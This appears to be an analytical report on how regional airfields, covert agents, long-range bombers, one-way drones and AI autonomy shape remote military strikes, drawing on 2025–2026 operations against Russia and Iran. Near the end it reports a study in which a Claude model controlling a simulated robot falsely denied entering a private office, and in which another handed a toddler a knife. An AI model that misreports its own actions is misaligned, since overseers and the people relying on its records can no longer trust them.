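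### Iranian attacks on the bases

Iran damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings and other structures at American bases in Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Oman and Jordan, according to the Associated Press. A Washington Post review of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found apparent damage to barracks, hangars or warehouses at more than half of the bases it examined. Iran also hit radars and satellite communications equipment, Army Times reported.

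Parked aircraft were easy targets. In March, Iranian attacks on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia damaged five refuelling tankers and an E-3 radar plane parked on an unprotected taxiway. In September, a strike on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan severely damaged an A-10 and lightly damaged eight F-15s. Iran also hit some Reaper drones on the ground. Early in the war, it had struck the British air base in Cyprus.

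The people who keep aircraft flying were in more danger than the drone crews, because the Reapers' pilots worked remotely, out of reach of enemy fire, while their mechanics were still at the airfields. The Associated Press counted 11 Americans killed in action by mid-September, all of them in Kuwait, Iraq, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, which host American forces.

The attacks made flying harder but did not stop it. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026), the military dispersed its forces around the region, often to new sites, to make them less vulnerable. Strikes on the naval base in Bahrain, a supply hub, forced the military to route supplies through more distant places such as Diego Garcia, in cycles of 14 to 18 days. Reapers were still patrolling around the Strait of Hormuz in May to help enforce a blockade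 of Iranian ports.

### Close enough to watch, close enough to be hit

Moving the airfields back would protect them only if they moved a long way. Prince Sultan is about 630 kilometres from the nearest point in Iran, Muwaffaq Salti about 870 and the base in Cyprus about 1,100. Iran hit all three bases, and a Reaper can comfortably cover the distance from any of them.

Suppose that an enemy's missiles reach R kilometres beyond its border and that the target is k kilometres inside. The nearest safe airfield is then R + k kilometres from the target. The Reaper in the earlier worked example can reach the target and return only if

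R + k < 3,000

The table shows the effect for a target 500 kilometres inside the border.

| Reach of the enemy's missiles | Distance from the nearest safe airfield to the target | Time on station | Launches a day for one orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 1,000 km | 13.3 hours | 1.8 |
| 1,000 km | 1,500 km | 10 hours | 2.4 |
| 2,000 km | 2,500 km | 3.3 hours | 7.2 |
| 2,500 km | 3,000 km | none | impossible |

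An enemy with long-range missiles can thus force a drone operator to choose between flying from an airfield under fire and using several times as many aircraft to maintain an orbit from farther away. Diego Garcia, about 4,100 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz, can serve as a supply hub but is too far away for Reapers based there to patrol the strait. In Boulding's model, a forward base creates a second peak of strength near the target, but the enemy is also strong there.

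Defending the nearer bases uses up interceptors that are slow to replace. During the war, American forces have used hundreds of THAAD interceptors, which destroy incoming ballistic missiles. Industry can make at most 96 a year, and each one takes almost three years to build. Dispersal is also difficult, because every additional site needs fuel, mechanics and a willing host.

### Cheaper drones and their range

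The Air Force had known for years that the Reaper was vulnerable. It shelved one plan for a successor in 2012, and another attempt in 2020 produced only market research. After the losses over Iran, it began looking for an aircraft cheap enough to lose. In a request to industry quoted by Wolfe (2026), the Pentagon called the reliance on small numbers of aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against increasingly cheap anti-aircraft weapons.

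Officials have mentioned a price near $10 million, before mission equipment, for the new drone, the Massed Modular Aircraft, and the Air Force wants at least 20 in service by fiscal year 2031 and 180 or more later, according to Defense Magazine's *The U.S. Air Force Pushes to Replace the MQ-9 Reaper*. In September Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, who leads modernisation, said the losses had sped up the effort. *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development* (McDonald, 2026) reported that a prototype could still take roughly three years.

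Much of the saving would come from leaving out equipment. The last Reapers the Air Force bought cost $16 million each, but a full set of sensors can raise the price to $50 million. The successor would let crews remove the expensive equipment before sending the drone into danger. A stripped drone is cheaper to lose, but it may need another aircraft to find its targets. Cantwell values the Reaper because it can find, follow and strike a target on its own.

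The effect on bases depends on the drone's range. In April the Air Force asked companies for a cheap surveillance drone that could fly at least 200 kilometres from its airfield and then stay over the area for at least four hours. Its goal was 1,500 kilometres and 20 hours.

| Drone | Distance to target | Time on station | Launches a day for one orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drone, minimum | 200 km | 4 hours | 6 |
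| New drone, goal | 1,500 km | 20 hours | 1.2 |
| Reaper in the worked example | 1,500 km | 10 hours | 2.4 |

A drone that met the goal would make distant airfields more useful, halving the launches that a Reaper needs at 1,500 kilometres. But at 300 km/h it would have to stay in the air for 30 hours, three more than the standard Reaper, and cost much less. A drone that met only the minimum could not reach the average target in Yemen from Djibouti, or fly from Qatar to Kabul. Maintaining a dozen orbits with it would take 72 launches a day from airfields within 200 kilometres of the targets, compared with about 22 for Reapers flying from 1,000 kilometres away. The drones could be replaced cheaply, but their mechanics and fuel would have to move closer to the enemy.

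## Attacks made without a regional airfield

An enemy can bomb a nearby airfield and a host government can close it, so attackers have good reason to do without one. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks inside Russia, Israeli agents fired drones and missiles inside Iran, and American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back. Russia and Iran have also fired large numbers of one-way drones. These cases are the best evidence that remote force can work without a forward base.

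### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones. The farthest base it hit, Belaya in eastern Siberia, is about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. Trucks carried the drones across Russia. The one near Belaya stopped about seven kilometres from the base, so its drones flew less than 0.2 per cent of the distance from Ukraine. In Boulding's terms, each truck was a single-use forward base, operating without the host country's consent.

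President Volodymyr Zelensky said the preparations took one year, six months and nine days (Axios, *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia*, 2025). Much of the work had to be done in Russia. The SBU relied on a Ukrainian couple living in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. They set up front companies, rented warehouses, bought vehicles, assembled the drones and hired truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The couple crossed into Kazakhstan four days before the attack. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said his service also had to bribe Russian customs officers, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported.

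The operation came close to failing at least once. A driver noticed the drones in his cargo and called the man who had hired him, who said they were for monitoring wildlife. The driver believed him, but a call to the police could have ended 18 months of work.

One of the five drivers died when his truck exploded on a highway in the Amur region. Russia held the other four for a year and four months on terrorism and explosives charges. A Moscow court released them on 16 September 2026, after prosecutors conceded that they had insufficient evidence of the men's involvement, according to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026). The case is still open, and the men have to stay in Moscow.

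The pilots were in Ukraine. Maliuk said they gathered at a command post at five in the morning, where each was assigned an aircraft to attack and given a model of the terrain around it. Zelensky said there was one pilot for each of the 117 drones. At the US Air Force's ratio of 10 pilots per orbit, that many pilots could staff 11 Reaper orbits around the clock. Maliuk would say only that the drones used "several types of communication". Analysts think that one of these was Russia's own mobile phone network. If so, Ukraine used a Russian network for its control link and needed neither a relay station like Ramstein nor anyone's permission to use one.

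Estimates of the damage differ widely:

| Who gave the estimate | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials, June 2025 | 41 | 12 |
| SBU, anniversary statement | no separate figure | 41 |
| US officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| The Washington Post, from satellite images | at least 12 | no separate figure |
| Russian defence ministry | "several" on fire | no figure |

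Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gives the American figures, and DW gives the Russian account. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* claims that 41 aircraft were destroyed, which contradicts what Ukrainian officials said in the month of the attack. The satellite count is a minimum, because cloud hid some of the airfields and Russia may have cleared away wreckage. The most credible range is about 10 to 13 aircraft destroyed. By the American figure, Ukraine launched about 12 drones for every aircraft it destroyed.

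The results also varied from base to base. Bombers burned at Belaya and at Olenya in the far north. At Dyagilevo, near Ryazan, the drones burned only grass. At Ivanovo, drones hit two radar planes, at least one of which had no engines. The truck meant for a fifth base, Ukrainka, exploded.

Russia can't easily replace the bombers, which have been out of production for decades. But according to StratNews Global, Christian Freuding, the German general who coordinated Berlin's military aid to Ukraine, estimated that the attack had damaged only about 10 per cent of the long-range fleet. He expected no immediate drop in Russian strikes, and Russian air attacks increased that month. Russia reportedly moved dozens of bombers to more remote airfields. Another attack of this kind would need new agents and a new cover story, and the police would be looking for it.

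### Israeli agents inside Iran

Twelve days after Spiderweb, Israel used many more people on the ground for a similar purpose. At 3 a.m. on 13 June 2025, about 70 commandos inside Iran opened fire with drones and missiles on anti-aircraft batteries and ballistic missile launchers. A second group attacked the next day. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reconstructed the operation from interviews with ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials.

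The two groups each had 14 teams of four to six members, or 112 to 168 people in all. Truck drivers had brought the weapon parts into Iran without knowing what they were, and other agents had stored the weapons there. According to the officials, none of the agents was Israeli. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had recruited Iranians and citizens of other countries, and it trained the attackers for about five months. The planning took more than a year.

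Some recruits wanted money, and others wanted revenge on the government. One team leader, whom ProPublica identifies only as S.T., was a student when militiamen arrested and tortured him. He agreed to work for Israel after the Mossad offered to arrange medical treatment for a relative. Recruiters usually met candidates in a third country, where psychologists watched the interviews and examiners gave lie-detector tests. A former Mossad officer described recruitment as "a process of gradual erosion" that begins with trivial requests.

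A senior Israeli official said the teams had destroyed every battery the air force assigned to them. Iranian media reported that they had missed their targets and fled without their equipment. Both sides had reason to present the outcome in their own favour. Israel lost no aircraft in the bombing that followed, which fits the official's claim, but Israeli airstrikes in 2024 had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

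The teams of agents made the first attack on Tehran's defences, so Israel did not need a base near the city for it. Their attack made it easier for Israeli aircraft to follow, and the air force then hit more than a thousand targets in 11 days of strikes. Israeli fighters could reach Tehran, about 1,600 kilometres away, from their own airfields.

Israel also killed people in these attacks, mostly by finding ways to treat them as fixed targets. The Mossad had mapped the bedrooms of 11 nuclear scientists, and aircraft fired missiles at those coordinates early on 13 June, killing all 11. Israel sent Iran's military leaders a false message summoning them to a meeting in a bunker, then bombed the bunker and killed 20. In 2020 the Mossad had killed one of Iran's leading physicists with a remote-controlled machine gun beside a road near his weekend house. The operator could be far away, but agents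 had to set up the gun.

### Bombers from Missouri

Israel had no bomb that could reach the uranium enrichment plant at Fordo, which Iran had built almost 300 feet (90 metres) under a mountain. Israeli planners considered sending commandos to blow it up from inside, but the head of the Mossad thought the plan far too risky. The United States had a large enough bomb and an aircraft that could carry it from a base at home.

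On the night of 21 to 22 June 2025, seven B-2 stealth bombers from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri dropped 14 of these bombs, each weighing 30,000 pounds, on Fordo and another enrichment site at Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at a third site, Esfahan. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the mission in a briefing the next morning, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). The flight to Iran took 18 hours, and all the weapons struck within 25 minutes.

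Tankers let the bombers attack without a nearby runway. In the transit formula, aerial refuelling raises E, the hours an aircraft can fly, until crew endurance or tanker supply becomes the limit. According to Air Mobility Command's *AMC and AFGSC commanders recognize tanker support for Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025), the tankers more than doubled the bombers' range, to over 13,000 miles (21,000 kilometres), and allowed a 36-hour mission "without the need for forward staging".

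That was true of the bombers but not of the tankers. More than two dozen tankers had flown to Europe days earlier, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tankers Deploy to Europe as US Weighs Options in Israel-Iran War* reported. Itamilradar (2025), a website that tracks military flights, found that tankers based in the Azores, at Morón in Spain and at Souda Bay in Crete took part in the mission. Portugal, Spain and Greece could therefore have made the mission harder by refusing the use of these bases. Nine months later, Spain closed Morón to flights for the next war with Iran.

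The bombers crossed the Mediterranean in international airspace, but every route from there to Iran passes over at least one other country. Caine said they met their escorts over land in "a narrow piece of airspace", without naming the country below. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers to clear the way. The Pentagon did not say where the fighters were based, but their short range means they probably flew from airfields or aircraft carriers in the region. More than 125 American aircraft took part, or about 17 others for each of the seven bombers.

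Caine said that the Americans also took advantage of "preparatory work" that Israel had done along their approach over the previous week and a half. The crews from Missouri thus benefited from Israeli bombing that the agents inside Iran had made easier.

The target, Iran's Fordo nuclear plant, was already well known. President Obama had revealed its existence in 2009, and United Nations inspectors had been inside. American specialists had studied the plant for more than 15 years, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025). Engineers developed the bomb with Fordo in mind and ran hundreds of test shots, Caine said in the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*.

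Learning what the bombs had done was harder, because someone would have to enter the bombed tunnels to see what was left. President Trump said the bombs had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but American and Israeli intelligence analysts were more cautious. Tamir Hayman, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, thought Iran might need only one or two years to return to the threshold of a bomb. In April 2026 the United States was still demanding the nuclear material buried at the sites, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that American forces might have to act again if Iran did not hand it over.

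The 2026 war also showed how often bombers can practically fly round trips from the United States. The Air Force flew 62 bomber missions against Iran in 38 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*. Only 18 were such round trips, or about one every two days. Itamilradar's *B-2 Spirits Strike Iran in Long-Range Mission from Whiteman AFB* (2026) found that at least 13 tankers supported a single mission by four B-2s.

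After Britain allowed the use of its bases, the Air Force moved nearly two dozen other bombers to Fairford in England. This roughly halved flight times, which had been as long as 37 hours from bases in the United States, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-1s and B-52s Pour into Europe for ‘More Bomber Pulses’ over Iran*. The Air Force could attack from the United States, but it preferred a closer base for a campaign, as one would expect from Wohlstetter's argument about repeated bombing.

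### Drones that do not return

A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target and so needs no landing place. It also reaches twice as far as the same aircraft would if it had to come home. A returning drone has to cover the distance twice, which limits its reach to vE/2, where v is its speed and E the hours it can fly. A one-way drone spends all its fuel on the outward flight, so d/v = E and its greatest reach is

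d = vE

On a one-way flight, the Reaper in the worked example would have a reach of 6,000 kilometres instead of 3,000. In May 2023 Ukraine attacked the Moscow area with the Bober, a one-way drone with a reported range of 600 to 1,000 kilometres. Moscow is about 450 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. If the Bober had to fly home, its reach would be 300 to 500 kilometres, and only the upper figure would be enough to get to Moscow.

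Giving up the return flight also gives a drone more time over its target, since time on station becomes E − d/v. A Reaper sent one way from Qatar could stay over Kabul for 12.2 hours instead of 4.3. But maintaining a continuous orbit would use up two Reapers a day, at a cost of about $59 million. The method makes economic sense only for cheap drones, which usually lack the sensors for a long search.

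Speed makes moving people a poor target for these drones. If a person can travel at u kilometres per hour, then by the time the drone arrives he may be as far from where he started as

r = u·d/v

A drone flying at 200 km/h takes five hours to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away. A refinery will not move in that time, but a man in a car averaging 40 km/h can travel 200 kilometres. A missile from a Reaper already overhead arrives in under a minute. The attacker could redirect the one-way drone in flight, but only if another source, such as a second aircraft or an informant, tracked the man for those five hours. A Reaper crew that sees children beside the target can also wait or return to base, whereas a one-way drone has to come down somewhere when its fuel runs low.

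An attacker can use these drones against cities, bases and factories night after night. Zelensky said that Russia had sent 1,567 drones and 56 missiles against Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026, an attack that killed 27 civilians. Russia needs no foreign host for such launches. The drones are also hard to destroy before launch. American forces hit 800 storage sites for Iran's one-way drones in 2026, but Iranian attacks continued into the night of the ceasefire.

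Many one-way drones are shot down before they reach their targets, because slow aircraft are easy to shoot down whether or not they have to return. Israel, the United States and their allies stopped nearly all the missiles and drones that Iran fired at Israel in 2024. Flying one way doubles a drone's range but still leaves some places out of reach. Yemen, for example, is more than twice as far from Nevada as a Reaper could fly one way.

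Of the methods in the table, the one-way drone comes closest to replacing the regional airfield, but only if the target doesn't move. The last row lists the Reaper for comparison.

| Method | Runway | People near the target | Permission | What the attacker knew beforehand | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiderweb | None; trucks brought the drones close | Two known agents, five unwitting drivers, bribed customs officers | None from Russia | Airfields, aircraft types and their weak points | Low: 18 months for one attack |
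| Israeli teams in Iran | None in Iran; Israeli airfields for the bombing that followed | 112 to 168 attackers, plus agents who stored weapons | None from Iran | A list of batteries and launchers | Low: two waves after more than a year of planning |
| US bombers, June 2025 | Missouri, with tankers in the Azores, Spain and Crete | No Americans reported; Israeli agents had helped weaken the defences | Tanker bases and a route over at least one country | Fordo, studied for 15 years | Moderate: 18 round trips from the US in 38 days of the 2026 war |
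| One-way attack drones | A launch site within range, but no landing place | None needed for a target visible on a map | None from the target; overflight if another country lies between | The target's fixed position | High: more than 1,500 in one attack |
| Reaper from a regional airfield | Within about 1,500 km for efficient coverage | Mechanics at the airfield; often informants or partners | Basing, overflight and sometimes the strike itself | A lead, which the crew can follow up from the air | High while the airfield and the sources last |

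## Which of these needs machine autonomy removes

The attacks of 2025 did without a regional airfield by using agents, tankers or one-way drones. Automation has a broader effect, because an aircraft that navigates, recognises targets or lands by itself needs fewer people to support it. By late 2026 software had taken over much of the work in cockpits and intelligence centres, most of which was already done far from the target, but very little of the work at the airfield.

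### Carrying on when the link fails

A Reaper that loses its link can fly home on autopilot, but it cannot finish its mission. To do that, it would have to find its way even where an enemy jams satellite navigation, recognise the target, and act on an order to fire that nobody could withdraw.

Weapons have long been able to navigate on their own. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Tomahawk cruise missiles found their way by comparing the ground below with stored maps and pictures. Language models can now plan routes too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, planned one for a rover on Mars. Nobody can steer a rover there live, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars.

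Automatic target recognition works best on targets with a distinctive shape or signal. Israel's Harpy, a one-way drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects a working radar and then dives at it without further commands. Both sides in Ukraine use small drones that keep flying towards a target once the pilot has marked it, so jamming over the last few hundred metres may not stop them. Ukraine's security service said that some of its Spiderweb drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. The service had a reason to play up its technology, but parked bombers suited the method because they don't move and few other objects share their shape.

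Other abilities have appeared only in demonstrations. In December 2025, Inside Defense covered a flight test run by Lockheed Martin. According to the company, AI adjusted the mission of a Stalker, a small surveillance drone, after an unexpected problem, while the same control system was directing a ground vehicle miles away in Kansas.

People are much harder for an autonomous drone to target than radars or bombers. Its software can follow a man the crew has pointed out, and it might match a limp or a car to a description, but somebody has to supply the description. A data link also lets people call off an attack. The crew in the 2021 Kabul strike missed the child on their video, but without a link no crew would have been watching. The Air Force has not announced a Reaper that can choose a target and fire at it after losing contact.

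A drone with onboard recognition could still use a much slower link. The older Reaper camera sent 3 to 10 megabits of video per second. If software on the aircraft analyzed the video and sent one 100-kilobyte picture a minute, the average would be about 13 kilobits per second, or 225 to 750 times less. The military would need less satellite capacity, and a slow signal is easier to protect against jamming than a fast one, but the crew would see only the pictures the software selected.

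### One crew for several aircraft

Take-off and landing by autopilot and satellite link have already made local pilots unnecessary at some airfields. According to Munguia, this also gives a Reaper more places to land in an emergency, though most Reaper crews had never taken off or landed one and needed training to supervise the automated procedure.

Autonomy would next reduce the number of distant crew members needed. In December 2023 a single crew controlled three Reapers at once in New Mexico, according to Airforce Technology. SOFX reported that the crew was one pilot and one camera operator and that the trial lasted about 30 minutes. Air Force Special Operations Command plans for crews to control several Reapers each at first, then a mixture of large and small drones, and finally whole formations from mobile or remote sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under a related plan,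 Reapers would release smaller drones in flight and one operator would handle several of them, according to Army Recognition.

How many drones a crew can handle depends on what the drones are doing. Let a be the share of the time that a drone needs its crew's full attention. If the busy moments are independent, the chance that at least two of three drones need attention at once is

3a²(1 − a) + a³

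A drone in transit might need full attention 5 per cent of the time, which puts the chance of a clash at 0.7 per cent. If drones following suspects need full attention 50 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The real figure would often be higher, because commanders gather several aircraft over one target before a strike and they all need attention at once.

Shared crews would therefore help most on long flights. In the worked example, an orbit over Kabul flown from Qatar keeps five drones in the air, four of them travelling, and needs 50 crews. If the drone over the city kept its own crew and the four travelling drones shared two crews, 30 would be enough. The orbit would still need six launches a day and the same fuel and mechanics.

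A half-hour flight of three drones over a test range is weak evidence of how autonomous drones would perform over months of operations. General Atomics still relies on Reaper pilots and is moving its own to North Dakota.

### Maven and language models in the Iran war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all of it. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many intelligence sources on a digital map. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplies the system. Every regional command was using it by March 2026, when the Pentagon decided to fund it permanently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

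Such systems now include large language models. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes that Claude served as an additional reasoning layer within Maven during the 2026 war. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a senior Pentagon official said that American forces also used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in the strikes. In January the Pentagon had announced Agent Network, a project to develop semi-autonomous software for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

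Maven's users reported large gains in speed. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley said threat warnings reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. A Reaper flies about 300 metres in three seconds, so a warning that fast can arrive before the drone enters a launcher's range, but only if someone has detected the launcher.

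The target count is poor evidence of what Maven contributed, because it also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had listed before the war. Nobody has shown how many targets the same forces would have hit without the software. Its accuracy is even less clear. In 2024 officers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg that their analysts identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the officials who praised the system's speed in Iran gave no error rate. An error rate of 2 per cent across the war's 13,000 targets would mean 260 mistakes.

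People can still carefully check the targets that a fast system proposes. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. A single Reaper orbit uses more people than that, with 95 processing its intelligence. Brennan's concern is whether analysts know when to question a recommendation, which depends on training and time as well as numbers.

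Faster strikes did not win the war either. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

How much faster confirmation helps in a strike on one person depends on what else the attacker has to wait for. Suppose an informant reports that a man is at a house in central Afghanistan, and analysts need four hours to confirm it. If a drone is already overhead, cutting those four hours to seconds lets the crew fire almost at once. If the drone has to fly five hours from Qatar, the total wait falls from nine hours to five, and the man can still leave before it arrives.

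### What software can learn without an informant

Analysis can only use what a source has recorded. Information theory has an exact statement of this, called the data-processing inequality. Let X be the fact the attacker wants, such as who is in a house. Let Y be everything the sensors recorded, and Z whatever a person or a computer works out from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If the video would look the same with or without a hostage in the cellar, I(X; Y) is zero, and so is I(X; Z), however good the software.

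Human analysts usually miss much of what a recording contains. Before the 2015 strike that killed two hostages, the CIA had counted only four of the six people who died in the compound. If more food was going in than four men eat, the video would have contained a clue that others were inside. A tired analyst could easily miss it, but software could compare every delivery.

Phone networks produce far more records than people can read. Researchers studied data from a Yemeni company that logged about 350 million calls and texts a month. Someone checking one a second would need 11 years to get through a month's records. Software can search them all for a phone that goes silent before every meeting, or two phones that always travel together.

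Searches like these can combine many weak clues. Suppose one man in a town of N adults is the target, and each of n independent clues is L times as likely to fit him as anyone else. The chance that a man who fits every clue is the target is

P = Lⁿ / (Lⁿ + N − 1)

With 10,000 adults and six clues that are each five times as likely to fit the target as anyone else, P is 61 per cent. Each clue is weak evidence alone, and a team of people could hardly check all six against 10,000 residents. But if two of the clues come from the same habit and should count as one, P falls to 24 per cent. A neighbour who knows the man by sight could then raise P to 99 per cent, if the neighbour's identification is 500 times as likely when the man is the target as when he is not.

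Attackers still need access to the recordings, which was already a weakness of phone intelligence in Yemen and Somalia. The same is true of camera footage. A computer might have recognised Zemari Ahmadi's water containers in time from the security footage that later helped to clear him, but only if the Americans had obtained it quickly.

Satellite images are easier to obtain because companies sell them. The sharpest commercial images show about 30 centimetres per pixel, enough to tell a bomber from a tanker but not to recognise a face, so they are most useful against bases, ships and other large objects. Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Weaker states can use the same tools, so forward bases and the ships near them may become easier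 to find.

When a target leaves traces in records the attacker can reach, software can replace some of what informants used to supply. A man who carries no phone, moves at night and trusts only relatives leaves few such traces. To find him, the attacker still needs one of those relatives as an informant, or the help of a government that has recruited one.

### Refuelling, arming and repair

Automation would remove few of the people a Reaper orbit needs at its airfield. One orbit involves 212 people in total. If software replaced all eight pilots and camera operators at the airfield, all 95 intelligence staff and two-thirds of the 54 people in mission control, the total would fall by about two-thirds, to 73. The number at the airfield would fall only from 63 to 55, because the remaining 55 are all mechanics.

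Replacing mechanics requires robots that can handle fuel hoses, missiles and engine parts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on related skills in simulation. Each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each of ten tasks five times, then attempted the task in ten new scenes, carrying over only its own notes and code.

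The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart every time, which is the closest of the ten tasks to a mechanic's work. Every model could walk the robot to its destination, but together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts and no laundry into the washing machine. The models had much more trouble with cloth and with awkward spaces, which are common in an aircraft, than with rigid parts in a known position.

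Google DeepMind's factory test used real robots on a narrower job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model for controlling robots. Humanoids running it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany moved metal brackets from bins into the right containers with 96 per cent success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not say how many attempts the robots made. The figure could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, and the first would be much weaker evidence.

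A success rate of 96 per cent is also too low for long jobs. A robot that completes each step with probability p completes a k-step job without a mistake with probability pᵏ. At 96 per cent per step, it would complete a 20-step job without a mistake 44 per cent of the time. To raise that to 99 per cent, it could fail only about once in 2,000 steps. A robot can retry a step after some mistakes, such as dropping a bracket, but dropping a missile is more serious.

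Safety around people is another obstacle. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. A false report would still matter on an airfield, because the next crew relies on the record of a mechanic's work.

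These limits may not last long. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the company Playground, reports that robot-control scores on its index rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the whole year before. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in the same three months. Robots remain slow, and most of the tasks set for real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace holds, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Even then, benchmark conditions would be very different from those on a windy airstrip at night.

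A base with a fully robotic ground crew would still need supplies. At 5.5 launches a day and 4,000 pounds of fuel per Reaper, an orbit over Kabul flown from Qatar would use about 10 tonnes of fuel a day. Robots could pump the fuel, but someone has to deliver it, along with missiles and spare parts. The base would still be within range of the same enemy missiles, though fewer people there would be at risk.

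### Permission and the new commands

Autonomy weakens the need for one of the four permissions a host government can give, permission to operate a relay station. A drone that needs no steering after launch needs no relay station, so Germany's consent would matter less. The need for permission for basing, overflight and strikes is the same whether a person or a computer flies the drone.

AI can also help the United States win consent from host governments. Brennan writes that CENTCOM reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia choose targets in Yemen, and that it has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. Both countries host American forces. A government that relies on American software for its own war has another reason to keep its airfields open to those forces, much as Pakistan's president valued the helicopters he received.

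The first American command devoted to autonomous weapons also depends on partners. US Southern Command, which covers the Caribbean and Central and South America, announced its Autonomous Warfare Command on 21 April 2026. SOUTHCOM (2026) called the region an ideal place to innovate, partly because of its "very capable and committed security partners". DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the new command's drones will probably carry out strikes as well as patrols and disaster relief. A spokesman told South that such systems help partners watch their own territory and decide when to intercept suspects. The Reapers in Colombia and Ecuador fit this pattern.

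On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a larger command for the whole Pentagon, meant to unite the services' scattered drone programmes and buy cheap drones in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Such a command needs approval from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law passes. The start-up money depends on a bill that may fail, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

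The memo also orders guidance for the services on robotics careers, so the Pentagon expects autonomous weapons to need their own specialists. The command could speed up purchases and training but would have no authority over a foreign government's runway or airspace.

| Need | Degree removed by late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Largely, for fixed or distinctive targets; little, for a particular person | Fielded: Tomahawk, Harpy and drones in Ukraine. Demonstrated: Lockheed's test with a Stalker |
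| Launch and recovery pilots | Almost entirely, where satellite landing is in use | Fielded on Reapers; mechanics still start and service the aircraft |
| Distant pilots | Partly, mainly for drones in transit | Demonstrated: one crew with three Reapers for about 30 minutes |
| Analysts | Much of the sorting and relaying; little of the judgement | Fielded: Maven in Iran, with warnings in 2 to 3 seconds and no published error rate |
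| Runway, fuel and maintenance | Hardly at all | Demonstrated: 61 of 100 simulated tasks; 96 per cent success at sorting brackets |
| Host-nation consent | Only for the relay, and only if the drone needs no steering | Autonomous commands that still work through partner governments |
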